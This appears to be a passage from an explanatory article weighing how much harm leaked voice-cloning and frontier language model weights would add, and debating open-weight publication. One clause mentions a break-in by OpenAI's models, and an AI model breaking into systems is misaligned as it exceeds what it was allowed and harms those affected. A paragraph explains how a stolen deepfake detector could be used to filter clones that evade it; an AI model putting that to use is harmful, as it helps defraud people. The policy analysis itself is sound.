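A leaked voice model probably wouldn't add much misuse by producing speech faster. A live conversation needs a model that answers without an awkward pause, and Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 97 milliseconds before the smaller Qwen3-TTS began to speak, about half the usual gap between two people in conversation. It then generated speech more than three times as fast as it would play. Those figures come from Alibaba's own optimised software, so an ordinary user may have to wait longer. But a person typing the next reply, or a language model writing it, also takes time, and a leaked voice model wouldn't reduce that delay.

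**More languages** could make a real difference. Qwen3-TTS covers Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, but not Arabic or Hindi, which each have hundreds of millions of speakers. XTTS-v2, an open model from 2023, can clone voices in both, but it was among the least convincing models in the English test by Baroudi and colleagues. A leaked model that spoke Arabic and Hindi well could therefore help criminals reach new victims, some of whom may never have heard of voice cloning.

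Commercial models work better in some languages than in others, though. In Mistral's tests, ElevenLabs v3 got 8.7% of words wrong in Hindi, compared with 0.5% in English. A vendor's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and researchers would need to test listeners in each language.

Customers' stored voices have no public substitute. A thief could use stolen recordings with a public model such as Qwen3-TTS, so the quality of the vendor's own model would matter little. The risk to customers therefore depends mainly on whether their recordings leak, rather than on whether the model does.

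**Knowledge of detection rules** would mostly help people trying to abuse the vendor's own service, and the vendor could change the rules. People running a private model may still want to fool a bank's detector, but public models can already help them do that. In seven of eight tests by Baroudi and colleagues, a standard detector flagged genuine recordings at least as often as clones made with Qwen3-TTS, a public model.

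A leak of the vendor's detector could be more serious than a leak of its written rules. An attacker could generate hundreds of clips, run them through the stolen detector and use only those that passed. When people use a public detector on the vendor's website, the vendor can limit the number of tries or notice repeated testing. The added harm would depend on whether banks, telephone companies or news organisations rely on the same detector.

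The largest additional harm would therefore probably come from stored voices and poorly served languages rather than from better English speech. A company should consider this when deciding what to protect first, because the model may be its most valuable property but not the most dangerous one to leak.

### Why a leading language model is different

Criminals may have no public alternative as good as the most capable language models. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because it was so good at finding security flaws.

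Someone who stole a model like that could use it to look for flaws in other software before the developers had fixed them. If no public model could find the same flaws, the leak would be responsible for nearly all of the resulting harm. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could expose millions of computers at once, whereas a slightly better synthetic voice would help a fraudster deceive a few more people.

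A leaked voice model's advantage would also shrink as public models improved. Meta published a successor to LLaMA only four and a half months after the original leaked in 2023. A delay still has value in security because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws first, but they have no similar way to repair people's ability to recognise a voice.

Many casual users would lack the equipment to run a leading language model, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could get it. Those are also the attackers most likely to steal the weights.

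### The dispute over publishing weights

How much misuse a leak adds depends on what developers have already published, so the question is tied to a wider dispute over open weights. In January 2026, Kyutai and Alibaba both published voice-cloning models, but Alibaba kept the weights of its stronger July model private, and Mistral withheld all of Voxtral 3 in October. Both later decisions could have been commercial, so they don't show that either company had come to see publication as dangerous.

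Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can test public models properly and build better detectors from their output. Users can also keep private data on their own computers, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the break-in by OpenAI's models. A person losing their voice to illness could clone it at home, leaving no recording on a vendor's server for someone to steal.

Opponents reply that publication is as irreversible as a leak, and that the developer can't enforce its safeguards in either case. Publishing a voice model also makes cloning available to people who would never search for stolen files. A public release can therefore cause more harm than a leak of the same model.

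The two sides often disagree about the right comparison. Kyutai's case for releasing a model that cloned voices no better than existing ones uses the same calculation as for leaks, and it is sound for a single release. But if ten developers in a row each publish a model that increases harm by 5%, each can truthfully say that it added little, while the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

Supporters can answer that benefits accumulate too, and that one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model a month later. That reply is persuasive for English voice cloning, where several equivalents exist, but much less so for the first public model to clone voices well in a neglected language, or the first to find security flaws as well as Mythos does, because nobody else has made that ability available.
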